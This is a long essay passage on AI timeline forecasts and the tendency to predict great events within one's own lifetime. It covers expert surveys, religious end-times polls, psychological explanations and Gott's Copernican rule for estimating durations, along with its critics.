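The wording of AI Impacts' question matters more than any of this. The 2024 respondents gave 2042 as the date when it would become possible to automate every task, but 2098 for every occupation, when a 25-year-old respondent would be 99. The two questions sound almost equivalent, and AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the 56-year difference. The respondents had the same remaining years for both questions, yet their date for tasks was a typical lifetime prediction, while almost none of them would live to see their date for occupations.

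The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent expert forecasts, from a panel surveyed in April and May 2026. Under its demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that is not mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

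The "if" affects which forecasters are making a lifetime prediction. Treated as one person's forecast, and multiplied by the 80% chance that the condition holds, the expert medians give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (80% × 50%) and a 60% chance by 2065 (80% × 75%). The chance reaches 50% in about 2057. A panelist of 52 who expects to live to 80 would see 2050 but not 2057, so a headline that reports only 2050 wrongly presents that panelist's even-odds forecast as a lifetime prediction.

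### When the predicted date is next year

Some forecasters now give dates so close that their own age hardly matters. The AI Futures Project, a small research group that publishes scenarios and forecasts of AI progress, has changed its dates four times in less than a year, not always in the same direction. In December, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of computer programming three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and Eli Lifland had concluded that the length of programming task AI could handle was doubling about every four months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's forecasts slightly.

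The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had forecast the earliest dates, gave this a 50% chance before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically.

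Such large, rapid revisions are a reason for caution about the newest date. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at less than 50%. The revisions don't resemble those of a date tied to the forecasters' lifespans, because their life expectancies didn't rise by three to five years in December 2025 and then fall again the following autumn.

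The lifetime test is close to useless for forecasts this short. In the imagined group aged 25 to 75, everyone expects to live at least five more years, so every forecast for 2027 is a lifetime prediction, however carefully it was made. The rise from 20% to 74% in the survey table is a milder case of the same effect, since the group's ages and motives stay the same and only the horizon gets shorter. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, finds that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years. Those shorter estimates would have made lifetime predictions more common even if no forecaster had a personal stake in the date.

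People who make short-range forecasts, such as weather forecasters predicting tomorrow's rain, nearly always expect to live to see the outcome. Discounting a prediction merely for that reason would mean discounting nearly every short-range forecast, including those that will come true.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers. In it, 22% said that AGI already exists, so the question of whether it will arrive in their lifetime no longer applies to them. Another 44% expected it within five years. The sample was small, and the survey's definition of AGI, a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, was looser than the Forecasting Research Institute's.

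The strong pattern can still be tested when forecasts are short. Under that pattern, a 30-year-old who expects to live to 80 would name a year in the 2070s, so an answer of 2027 is about 50 years earlier than the pattern predicts.

There is little recent evidence about age, but some of it counts against the strong pattern. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the 421 participants in a forecasting exercise as junior people with "short-ish timelines". A reader of *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts, thought that older people, usually researchers, tended to expect improvements in AI to come later, whereas under the strong pattern they would expect them sooner.

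Neither observation is a proper comparison of ages. The organisers of the exercise Epoch AI describes recruited mostly through the social network X and an AI newsletter, which would attract people who already expected fast progress. The reader gave an impression of a collection that its compiler calls a convenience sample. Older researchers may also work on different problems from younger ones, or remember more waves of enthusiasm, so even a solid link between age and predicted date could not be attributed to mortality without further work.

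Surveying the same people repeatedly as they age would separate these explanations better than surveying new people. The Forecasting Research Institute already does this over short periods. It asked 264 experts and superforecasters the same question about AI's effect on society in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. Nine months is too short to distinguish the strong pattern from a fixed horizon, but the institute could do so if it recorded the panelists' ages and kept asking them over many years when they expect AGI.

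## Why people expect the great event in their own time

A forecaster's age explains almost none of the variation in predicted dates for AI, yet predictions that a great event will happen within the predictor's lifetime are common, including among people who don't publish forecasts. Writers have attributed them to hope, a failure of imagination, the news, the rewards of publicity and the way we collect predictions. These causes would lead to different patterns in who makes such predictions, which dates they choose and whether they expect something good or bad.

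### How many people expect to see the end

A cycle of the Mayan calendar was due to end in 2012. In March of that year, the polling company Ipsos asked 16,262 adults in 21 countries how far they agreed with the statement "I believe the world will come to an end during my lifetime". In *Mayan Prophecy* (2012), Ipsos reported that 4% agreed strongly and 10% somewhat.

Surveys in the United States give higher figures, but these vary widely. The Pew Research Center asked Americans about the return of Jesus in 2010 and again in 2022. *Single-Year Change in Views of Democracy and Society* reports another national survey, which asked 12,947 people in 2022 whether "the chaos in America today" shows that "we are living in what the Bible calls 'the end times'". In *End of World Beliefs Are Common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people,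 then gave it to 1,409 American adults.

| Survey | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, United States, 2010 | Jesus will definitely or probably return by 2050 | 41% |
| Ipsos, 21 countries, 2012 | The world will end during my lifetime | 14% (22% in the United States) |
| Pew, United States, 2022 | We are living in the end times | 39% |
| Pew, United States, 2022 | Jesus will definitely or probably return in my lifetime | 10% |
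| *Single-Year Change*, United States, 2022 | America's chaos shows that these are the end times | 43% (19% strongly or very strongly) |
| Billet and colleagues, United States, 2026 | The world will end in my lifetime | About a third |

Most Americans who were under 40 in 2010 could expect to be alive in 2050, so the drop from 41% to 10% in Pew's surveys is surprisingly large. The most likely reason is that the 2022 survey let people who believed that Jesus would return say they weren't sure whether it would happen in their lifetime, and 27% of Americans did. The question about chaos had the opposite problem, because it offered several degrees of agreement but only one way to disagree. Billet and colleagues recruited people from six religious groups, including Jews and Muslims, so the one-third they found may not match the whole country exactly.

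This expectation also varies widely by country. In the 2012 survey, 22% of people in Turkey and the United States expected the world to end in their lifetime, compared with 8% in Great Britain and 6% in France. A fear of death that everyone shares can't explain the gap by itself, and neither can publicity about the Mayan calendar. In Indonesia, 19% expected the end in their lifetime, but only 4% thought the calendar marked it. Differences in religious teaching are a more plausible cause. In *Apocalyptic Views Are Surprisingly Common Among Americans*, a report on Billet's study, Petrova (2026) notes that nonreligious participants felt the end was less imminent than religious participants did.

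### Hope of escaping death

According to Kevin Kelly's *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Maes explained her colleagues' predictions by their hope of copying their minds into machines before they died. A hope like this should affect only predictions of welcome events, especially those that could save the predictor's life. Hope alone wouldn't necessarily produce dates just before death, since someone who only wanted to be rescued would predict rescue next year. She would choose the latest year that could still save her only if she also believed the technology was very hard to build.

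The colleagues who were counting on this were all men. Maes guessed that women might want it less because pregnancy and birth already give them a physical way to copy themselves. PsyPost's *Why Do Men Support Life Extension Technologies More Than Women* (2020) describes research by Uri Lifshin and colleagues that found more support among men, as her guess would predict, though other causes could explain the difference. Lifshin warns that people might answer differently if they could actually choose to live indefinitely.

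Most experiments on death and technology are based on terror management theory, which holds that people control their fear of death by believing that they, or something they belong to, will survive their death. Researchers typically remind some participants that they will die, then compare their beliefs with those of the other participants.

In *Mortality Salience, Religiosity, and Indefinite Life Extension*, Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2018) found that, among people who were not very religious, either a reminder of death or an essay arguing that medicine could extend life indefinitely lowered belief in an afterlife and raised support for life extension. *Natural but Not Supernatural Literal Immortality Affirmation* describes an experiment with 360 atheists. Those who read about an afterlife defended their secular outlook more strongly after a reminder of death, but those who read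 about medical life extension did not, perhaps because the prospect of a longer life had already reassured them.

In *Gender, Life Extension and Terror Management*, 110 American undergraduates thought about their own death and then read an article about life extension, an afterlife or teleportation. Reading about life extension made thoughts of death come to mind less readily among the men. But dividing 110 people by sex and article leaves about 18 in each group, which is too few to be confident that men and women differ.

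Reminders of death may also strengthen older hopes, such as belief in reincarnation. In *Coping with Mortality Salience*, a Chinese experiment with 140 participants, this belief averaged 3.73 among people reminded of death and 3.10 among the rest. The estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be close to zero.

The method is also open to doubt. In the Many Labs 4 project, 21 laboratories repeated a classic terror management experiment and found no effect from reminding people of death.

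Even if all these results hold up, they concern what people support or find comforting, not when they expect a technology to arrive. *Would You Exchange Your Soul for Immortality?* similarly links approval of mind copying to beliefs about the afterlife, but someone can approve of a technology and think it is 300 years away. A better experiment would remind half of a group of forecasters of their own deaths, then ask everyone when people will be able to copy minds and when a crew will land on Mars. If hope affects forecasts, the reminded half should give earlier dates than the others for mind copying but not for Mars.

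AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also expect it sooner, a simpler test that doesn't require reminding anyone of death. If they do, wishful thinking could be the reason, though optimists about AI might also have other reasons to expect fast progress.

### Predictions of doom

Hope is least convincing as an explanation when the predicted event is a disaster. For example, an engineer who expects machines to kill everyone within ten years doesn't choose that date because it comforts him.

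Many religious predictions of doom include a rescue, so hope can still explain some of them. According to Petrova, evangelical Protestants and Muslims in Billet's study tended to see the end of the world as a step towards something better. Lifshin told PsyPost that five studies had found that people who believed in an immortal soul could accept end-of-the-world scenarios more easily than people who did not. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people can tolerate distressing threats if they expect a utopia afterwards and believe that their own actions matter.

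If hope makes people predict earlier dates, those who welcome the end should expect it sooner than those who dread it. The comparison between religious and nonreligious participants fits this. However, a church that teaches its members to welcome the end may also teach them that it is near, and a survey taken at a single time can't separate the effect of that teaching from the effect of hope.

Nonreligious people who expect a catastrophe don't usually expect anyone to save them from it, so fear is a more obvious explanation in their case. People in Billet's study who felt that the end was close also judged global risks to be more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures such as martial law. These links held after the researchers allowed for neuroticism and political conservatism. But the study can't show whether alarming news makes the end seem near or a belief that the end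 is near makes the news more alarming.

### Picturing the world after one's own death

Kevin Kelly offers another explanation, which does not depend on hope. He thinks change has become so fast that people can no longer imagine the world after they die, so they place the events they forecast within their own lifetimes. He calls death a "personal mini-singularity" because the future beyond it is unknowable.

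This explanation should apply as much to disasters as to welcome events. It also gives no reason to expect dates to cluster just before the predictor's death, since next year is easier to picture than the last year of one's life. But it implies that older people should predict nearer dates. If people aged 25 to 75 all expected to live to 80, and each picked a random year from the rest of their life, the correlation between age and how many years ahead they predicted would be about −0.6. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, which counts heavily against the explanation, at least for predictions about AI.

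Kelly's account also fits the historical record poorly. He says that people once could not imagine their own existence after they died, and that they have only now become unable to imagine anyone's. If so, lifetime predictions should have been less common when one generation lived much like the next. Yet Paul and the Christians of Thessalonica expected Christ to return in their lifetimes, when the world changed far more slowly than it does now.

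A further difficulty is that *The Maes-Garreau Point* also argues that a society's official "Future", its far-away utopia, must always lie at least a lifetime ahead, because nobody can imagine that part of the future. The singularity is supposed to be unimaginable too, so by this argument people should place it after their deaths. Kelly could answer that people can picture the day the singularity arrives but not what follows. But the same could be true of utopia, so his explanation would allow dates either before or after death and would therefore predict very little.

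### The pull of current events

We know this year's wars and inventions in detail, but we know little about most events of 1600 and nothing about those of 2300. Present events may therefore seem more important than they will turn out to be. If this is why people expect the great event soon, dramatic news, good or bad, should lead people of all ages to predict earlier dates. They should then predict later dates again as the news loses its force.

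Joseph Risi, the historian Matthew Connelly, the sociologist Duncan Watts and their colleagues studied how well people recognise important events as they happen. They scored 1,952,029 US State Department cables from 1973 to 1979 by how important each had seemed at the time, based on markings such as its secrecy level and whether it needed the attention of the president or secretary of state. Then they checked which cables the department's historians had chosen, decades later, for the official record of American foreign policy. The historians chose only 1,723, fewer than one in a thousand.

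Risi and his colleagues tested the score on cables from 1979, using the cut-off that best balanced false alarms against misses. The score marked 770 cables as historic, but historians had chosen only 17 of them, or about 2%. The historians also chose 151 cables that the score missed. Cables with the highest scores were only four percentage points more likely to be chosen than those with the lowest, according to Scientific American. The magazine quotes Connelly blaming "a kind of narcissism of the present".

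The study is weaker evidence of narcissism than that quotation suggests. Important cables were so rare that even a useful warning sign would usually be wrong. A cable above the cut-off was still about 40 times as likely to be chosen as one picked at random. The researchers also trained a machine-learning model on earlier cables and the historians' choices. The model could use what each cable was about, and self-importance could not have biased it, but it was right about only 27 of the 200 cables it marked as historic. Also, a diplomat who marks a message secret or urgent isn't claiming that historians will care about it.

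The diplomats' markings worked better for the largest events. Of the ten cables with the highest scores, eight concerned events such as the Iranian Revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. The clearest misses involved changes that were still under way. The historians later included an unclassified administrative cable about the department's policy against hiring gay people. The machine-learning model gave it one of the lowest scores of any cable they chose.

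All the cables come from the same seven years, so they can't show whether people overrate their own era compared with others. To test that, researchers would need to ask people in different decades which period of history was most important, and see whether each generation chose its own.

AI researchers' expected date changed by 12 years between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The change seems to be an effect of dramatic news, but ChatGPT was also evidence about what machines could do, so a careful forecaster might have changed the date too. If excitement were the only cause, the date should have moved later again once people got used to chatbots, but in the next survey it was five years closer.

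### What believers do after the date passes

The best-known psychological account of failed prophecy concerns Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that beings from space sent messages through her handwriting. In 1954 she predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers before it struck. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to be believers.

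The psychologists' book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reports that the group became more committed after the saucers failed to come. Early on 21 December, Martin received a new message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had been turning reporters away now began contacting them. Festinger attributed this to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with something else one knows. People who have given up a great deal for a belief find it painful to abandon, so if they have fellow believers to support them, they may try to make the belief feel more secure by winning converts.

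Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, disputes almost every part of this story. Using Festinger's newly available papers, which include the researchers' own notes, he found that the group was seeking converts long before the predicted date. Charles Laughead, a doctor and leading member, sent out an announcement of the flood in August, and the magazine *Roundhouse* printed it in September, although Festinger and his co-authors wrote that apparently nobody had published it. The notes also describe Laughead and others working hard to persuade five visiting teenage boys that they were among the people who would be saved.

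The researchers also influenced what they were supposed to be observing. Martin's followers believed that Riecken, whom they called Brother Henry, had a high spiritual rank. When the saucers didn't come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out of the house. He later came back and said his doubts were gone. Martin, who had been in despair, brightened and began to write the message that became the book's main evidence.

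The group soon broke up. In 1955, Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a spaceship to pick her up. She later taught new followers for many years. They compiled her teachings in 24 volumes, which contain no defense of the prediction or of the message that explained its failure.

Thomas Kelly argues convincingly that the group's behaviour was not a clean test of Festinger's theory, but his evidence about what the members privately believed is weaker. Martin may have stopped mentioning the flood because it embarrassed her, and Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife ever formally took back their belief. On the night itself, Laughead told Riecken that he had given up almost everything and could not let himself doubt. This closely fits Festinger's theory, although Riecken had just asked him for reassurance. *Did Leon Festinger Commit Some Sort of Research Fraud?*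 (SocraticGadfly, 2025) quotes a report in The Debrief that not everyone thinks the new findings completely overturn the book.

Evidence from other groups doesn't support the claim that failed predictions make believers recruit harder. Thomas Kelly cites studies of three groups whose predictions failed. A Pentecostal group did not start seeking converts, a Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm, and the Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less.

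Cognitive dissonance could still help explain why some people set another date after the first one fails, but not why the first date was so close, because no prediction of theirs had failed when they chose it.

### Rewards for a date that is near but not too near

A forecaster who says the world will change in 200 years won't attract much attention. If she says it will change next month, people will soon know whether she was right. A date about twenty years away is close enough to matter to her audience, but many of them will have forgotten the prediction by then.

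If forecasters choose dates this way, the audience's lifespan should matter more than their own. A 75-year-old scientist speaking to students could keep their interest with a date 30 years ahead, even though he didn't expect to see it. He could also safely name a date ten or fifteen years ahead, since he would probably not live to answer for it. This nearer date would fall just after his death, whereas Maes's explanation puts the date just before. The collection of 37 AI predictions shows no cluster just before or just after the predictor's expected death, and only three dates fall in the five years after it.

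The popularity of dates 16 to 25 years ahead fits the reward explanation, but it could also reflect a sincere belief that the work will take about a generation. We can therefore infer little about motive from the horizon alone. To find out whether publicity affects dates, researchers could ask the same people for a private forecast and a public one.

Martin and Laughead plainly enjoyed attention, but they made a prediction that would soon be tested. Laughead said that a man with a million dollars couldn't buy the kind of publicity they were getting, and Martin's husband told an observer that she lived by it, according to notes quoted by Thomas Kelly. Laughead began announcing the flood only four months before it was due. He lost his job at a university health centre shortly before the date, partly because he kept promoting the prediction, and afterwards faced accusations of insanity. AI researchers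 who predict superhuman machines for next year also risk being proved wrong soon, which a forecaster interested only in safe publicity would avoid.

### Which predictions we get to see

Selection can produce many lifetime predictions even if no individual is biased. Suppose 1,000 people expect a transformative event, and their dates are spread evenly over the next 200 years, so that 250 expect it within 50 years. If a fifth of those 250 publish their predictions because the matter seems urgent, but only 2% of the other 750 do, readers see 50 near predictions and 15 distant ones. About 77% of published predictions then fall within 50 years, although only 25% of the people expected the event that soon.

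If this explanation is right, the excess of near dates should shrink when researchers choose whom to ask. The evidence for AI fits this well. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers expected a much longer wait than was usual in collected predictions. But people might give more cautious dates in a survey than in public, so some of this difference could come from rewards instead.

Selection through publication can't explain the polls about the end of the world. Ipsos asked people whether or not they already had a date in mind, and 14% agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Something else must have led them to expect it, even if many of them had barely thought about it before answering.

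The historical record is also selective. Lists of failed prophecies leave out those with distant dates, and studies of failed predictions tend to favour groups that survived, because dissolved groups are harder to find. Thomas Kelly re-examined five groups that an influential 1985 review had used to show that religious movements survive failed predictions. Two had fallen apart immediately, a third had lost many members, and he could not verify what happened to a fourth. The Adventists and Jehovah's Witnesses are well known partly because they survived, so they are a poor guide to how most believers respond.

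### Comparing the causes

More than one cause can affect the same prediction. A young man may learn from his church that the end is near, take frightening news as a sign that it is starting, and find a publisher because his book gives a date. The table compares what each cause would add.

| Cause | What it predicts that the others do not | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hope of escaping death | Dates just before death, and only for welcome events, especially those that could save the predictor | Little for AI dates. Some experiments link death to support for life extension, but they did not measure predicted dates. Hope cannot explain doom without rescue |
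| Difficulty picturing the world after one's death | Dates spread over the rest of the predictor's life, for good and bad events alike | Against it for AI, because age and horizon are almost unrelated |
| Prominence of current events | Dates move closer for all ages after dramatic news, then drift back | Mixed. AI dates moved closer after ChatGPT but did not drift back by the next survey |
| Religious teaching | Large differences between countries and faiths, whatever people's ages | Moderate. Between 6% and 22% of people in the countries polled in 2012 expected the end in their lifetime |
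| Rewards for publicity | Public dates differ from private ones, and suit the audience's lifespan | Weak. A horizon of about 20 years fits, but so does sincere belief |
| Selection | Near dates are more common in published predictions than in surveys | Good for AI predictions, but it cannot explain opinion polls |
| Cognitive dissonance | Believers set new dates and recruit harder after a failure | Some groups set new dates, but most of the studies found no increase in recruiting |

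## What elapsed time alone can tell us about when an event will come

One way to estimate the probability of a transformative event is to use only the time that has passed without one, rather than forecasters' judgments. J. Richard Gott published a formula for this in 1993, based on an idea he had at the Berlin Wall.

Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, while travelling around Europe. In a New Yorker interview quoted by the blog Farnam Street, he recalls that the timing of his visit wasn't special, so he treated it as a random moment in the Wall's existence, with a 50% chance of being in the middle half. If he was at the start of that half, the Wall had stood for a quarter of its total time and would last another 24 years. If he was at the end, it had stood for three-quarters of its total time and would last only another two years and eight months. Gott told a friend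 there was a 50% chance that the Wall's remaining time would be between those limits. It fell 20 years later, within the range he gave.

### From a random moment to a formula

Suppose a thing has lasted T years so far and will last D years in total. If you observe it at a random moment, the fraction of its existence that is already over, T/D, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The thing will last at least another t years only if D is at least T + t, which is the same as saying that T/D is at most T/(T + t). The chance that a random number between 0 and 1 is that small is T/(T + t). Therefore

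chance of lasting at least another t years = T/(T + t)

chance of ending within t years = t/(T + t)

When t equals T, both chances are 50%, so a thing is as likely as not to reach twice its present age.

For a 95% range, Gott leaves out the first and last 2.5%, or one-fortieth, of a thing's existence. A thing of age T then has between T/39 left, if one-fortieth of its existence remains, and 39T left, if only one-fortieth has passed. Gott took our species to be 200,000 years old, which gave a 95% range of 5,100 to 7.8 million more years.

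### Four starting dates for one event

Gott also used the rule to estimate the wait for an event. In October 1999, a reporter asked him when the Dow Jones average would next have a record one-day fall. The last record was 723 days old, so he gave 95% odds that the wait would end between 7 November 1999 and the end of 2076. The Dow had a record fall on 14 April 2000.

We can treat history without a transformative event as a wait of the same kind. The table gives the chance that the wait ends within 50 years, the time left for a 30-year-old who expects to live to 80.

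| Counting from | Years so far | Chance that the wait ends within 50 years | 95% range for the remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 0.017% | 7,700 to 11.7 million years |
| The beginning of farming | 10,000 | 0.5% | 256 to 390,000 years |
| The beginning of industry | 250 | 17% | 6 to 9,750 years |
| The beginning of AI research, in 1956 | 70 | 42% | 2 to 2,730 years |

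The highest of the four chances is 2,500 times the lowest, though all four are for the same 50 years. Counting people or technical progress instead of years would give different figures.

The rule doesn't help us choose a row. The formula needs a value for T, and the present lies within all four periods. But the present can't be a random moment in all of them, because they all end with the same event, which can't have both a 42% and a 0.017% chance of happening by 2076.

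In *Against the Copernicans* (2007), the philosopher Brian Weatherson found a similar contradiction using two plays. Suppose play A has run for 100 weeks and play B for 10. The rule gives B a 50% chance of still running in 10 weeks. The two plays have also been running together for 10 weeks, so the rule gives a 50% chance that both will still be running then. Both figures can be right only if A is certain to be running whenever B is, which we have no reason to believe.

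One of Weatherson's readers replied that the rule doesn't apply to A. Anyone who sees both plays running can't have come during the weeks when only A was open, so the visit isn't random within A's run. This removes the contradiction, but by the same reasoning, people who know that AI research is under way couldn't count from the first *Homo sapiens*, and people who have used ChatGPT couldn't count from 1956. Counting from ChatGPT's release four years ago gives a 93% chance of a transformative event within 50 years, and counting from the release of the next famous product would give a higher figure.

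A more sensible starting date is when the event first became possible. For an asteroid strike, that is long before there were people, and for a nuclear war it is 1945. But choosing that date requires knowing what causes the event, and the rule was attractive because it seemed to work without that knowledge.

Even if 1956 is the right start, 42% is probably too high for a singularity. Gott's prediction about the Dow allowed that people might stop recording the index. The wait for a singularity could likewise end without one if people gave up AI research. It also isn't clear that we are asking at a random moment. Gott happened to be passing the Wall, but many people are asking about the singularity now because AI has recently improved quickly.

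The rule also makes an early end very probable whenever a wait has just begun. When Herbert Simon made his twenty-year prediction about machines in 1965, AI research was nine years old, so the rule would have given him a 69% chance of being right. Founders of new fields often make their boldest predictions in the first decade, so 1965 can't be dismissed as an unlucky moment to apply the rule. Used this way, the Copernican principle can support lifetime predictions as easily as count against them.

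### Forty-four shows and 313 leaders

On the day *Nature* published his paper, 27 May 1993, Gott found 44 shows listed as running in New York and phoned the theatres to ask when each had opened. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within his 95% ranges, and the other four had already outlasted the lower limits of theirs. *Marisol* had been open for a week and closed ten days later. *Cats* had run for 3,885 days and ran for another 2,663.

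That record is less impressive than it sounds, because the upper limit of each range is 1,521 times the lower one. For *Cats*, the range was 100 days to 415 years. Caves points out that anyone could be just as successful by writing down a range that wide without any analysis.

Gott's study of the 313 heads of state and government in power on the same day was a stricter test, since about 5% of the predictions should fail. By July 2003, 295 had succeeded, 17 had failed and one was undecided, a success rate of 94.55%.

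Most of that success comes from how Gott chose the leaders. If we take everyone in power on an arbitrary day, about 95% of them should be in the middle 95% of their time in office, whether leaders typically last two years or twenty. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the rule predicts any one leader's future. Gott quotes better support from Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle, who studied 2,256 leaders and found that time already in power was their best predictor of how much longer a leader would stay.

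Another of Weatherson's readers used the Berlin Wall to show that a rule with a 95% success rate can fail when the answer matters most. On 1 November 1989, the Wall was 28 years old, so the rule gave a 97.5% chance that it would stand for at least another eight and a half months. It fell eight days later. Anyone who had applied the rule every month since 1961 would have been right about 95% of the time, but wrong in the last months before the Wall fell.

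The probability the rule gives a particular outcome is more informative than its 95% range. In 1996, when the Chicago White Sox had not won baseball's World Series since 1917, Gott predicted that they would win one between 1999 and 5077 if the team still existed. They won in 2005. In a second paper on the rule, in 2008, Caves calculated that it had given them a 10% chance of winning by then, compared with 26% if all 30 clubs had an equal chance each year. The Chicago Cubs had not won since 1908, and the rule gave them a 50% chance of waiting at least another 99 years, compared with 3.5% if every club had an equal chance. The Cubs won in 2016.

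For both baseball teams, the number of competing clubs gave a better forecast than the length of the fans' wait, but two teams are far too few to refute the rule.

### What changes when you learn the age

Caves accepts that Gott's formula is correct for something whose age you don't know. He imagines a fan at a Cubs game announcing that half the people there are in the first half of their lives. This would surprise no one, because it is roughly true of any crowd of mixed ages. But the fan would be wrong to tell the 60-year-old in the next seat that he had a 50% chance of living to 120. Once you know the man is 60, the relevant comparison is with other 60-year-olds, almost none of whom reach 120.

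Applying the rule to a woman at her 50th birthday party would be the same mistake. It would give her a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150.

The correct calculation uses what you know about typical durations. Let Q(x) be the share of things of a certain kind that last at least x years. Then

chance of lasting at least another t years, given age T = Q(T + t)/Q(T)

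For the man at the game, this is the number of people who reach 120 divided by the number who reach 60. It doesn't matter whether you met him at a random moment, because his age only rules out death before 60.

A young age favours a short total duration, as drawing ball number 7 favoured the small urn, but Caves argues that an observer's greater chance of finding something long-lasting cancels this effect. Suppose a city opens equal numbers of shows that run for 10 weeks and shows that run for 100. On any given night, ten times as many long shows are playing, because each stays open ten times as long. If you walk into a theatre at random, the odds are 10 to 1 that you are watching a long show. Then you learn that the show is in its fifth week. A 10-week show spends a tenth of its run in its fifth week and a 100-week show only a hundredth, so this is ten times more probable for a short show.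 The odds return to even, as they were on opening night. The Bayesian version of the derivation that Gott adopted leaves out the visitor's greater chance of finding a long show.

For some things, age has no bearing on how much longer they will last. Caves gives the example of an atom in an excited state that lasts 20 minutes on average and has the same chance of ending in every minute. If the atom has been excited for 15 minutes, its chance of staying excited for another hour is 5%, the same as when it started, but Gott's rule gives 20%. Similarly, if we knew the yearly chance of a large asteroid strike, knowing that our species has survived for 300,000 years would not change our estimate for the next 50.

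Information about typical durations can change the estimated chance of extinction too. Gott notes that mammal species last about two million years on average and die out at a roughly constant rate. A typical species therefore has a 0.0025% chance of dying out in the next 50 years, while the table's first row gives 0.017%, almost seven times as much. Neither figure accounts for dangers that people have created, such as nuclear weapons, which no earlier mammal had.

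Gott agrees that more information can improve a prediction. When his paper appeared, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, and the rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days. The terms of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295. Using the constitutional term limit and the chances of death, resignation and re-election narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton left 2,795 days later, which was within all three ranges. Gott compares the widest range to a weaker telescope, which locates a star less precisely but still correctly. The comparison works for the ranges, but the rule also gave Clinton a 50% chance of being out of office by 1 October 1993, which nobody who knew that presidents serve four-year terms would have accepted.

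### Six old dogs

In late 1999, Caves emailed his physics department to ask about people's pets and compiled a notarized list of 24 dogs. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six dogs over ten years old, at odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its current age.

If the rule was right, each dog had a 50% chance of reaching twice its age. Gott would win $2,000 half the time and lose $1,000 the other half, for an average gain of $500 a dog, or $3,000 in all. (Caves gave the total as $6,000 in his first paper and corrected it in 2008.) Gott would lose money overall only if fewer than two of the six dogs lived that long, which had an 11% chance of happening under the rule.

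*Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (Physics World, 2000) quotes Gott's refusal: "I don't do bets." He also thought the terms were unfair, because the rule applies to a dog picked at random and the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. He expected the 95% ranges to be right for at least 22 of the 24 dogs, since only two puppies had any chance of outliving their upper limits. By June 2008, Caves had confirmed that all six old dogs were dead.

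Gott was probably right about the 24 dogs, but only because his ranges should work for nearly any mixed group. Caves objects that Gott keeps making predictions about single things whose ages he knows, such as *Nature* or the human species, but defends the rule only for whole samples. You have to know how long dogs live to exclude a 12-year-old dog for being old. Nobody has a sample of other civilisations' waits for a transformative event, so we can't tell whether our own wait has just begun or is nearly over.

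### When you have no idea how long something lasts

The philosophers Monton and Kierland defend Gott for cases like this one in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*. They imagine a visitor to a park on another planet who knows nothing about its geysers. A clock beside one geyser shows that it has been erupting for 10 minutes, and a clock beside another shows 10 years. It seems reasonable to expect the second to keep erupting for longer. She would be amazed if it stopped just as she arrived.

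The reasoning needs a prior for the geysers' total durations. Suppose that each time their age doubles, half of those still erupting stop. The share that lasts at least x years is then proportional to 1/x, and Caves's formula becomes

Q(T + t)/Q(T) = T/(T + t)

which is Gott's rule. In this case, the chance that a thing ends in the next short interval, measured per year, is one divided by its age. At 10 years old the risk is 10% a year, and at 100 it is 1%.

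Such a prior is called *scale-free* because it has no typical duration built into it. Gott writes it as 1/D and Caves as 1/D², where D is the total duration, but they get the same predictions. Caves's version describes things when they begin, while Gott's describes things as a random visitor finds them. The visitor's chance of finding a thing is proportional to D, so multiplying 1/D² by D gives Gott's version.

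Gott illustrates the prior with a problem from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. A traveller arrives in an unfamiliar town, and the first tram she sees is number 100. If the trams are numbered from 1 upwards and she has no idea how big the town is, there is a 50% chance that it has at least 200 trams and a 10% chance that it has at least 1,000.

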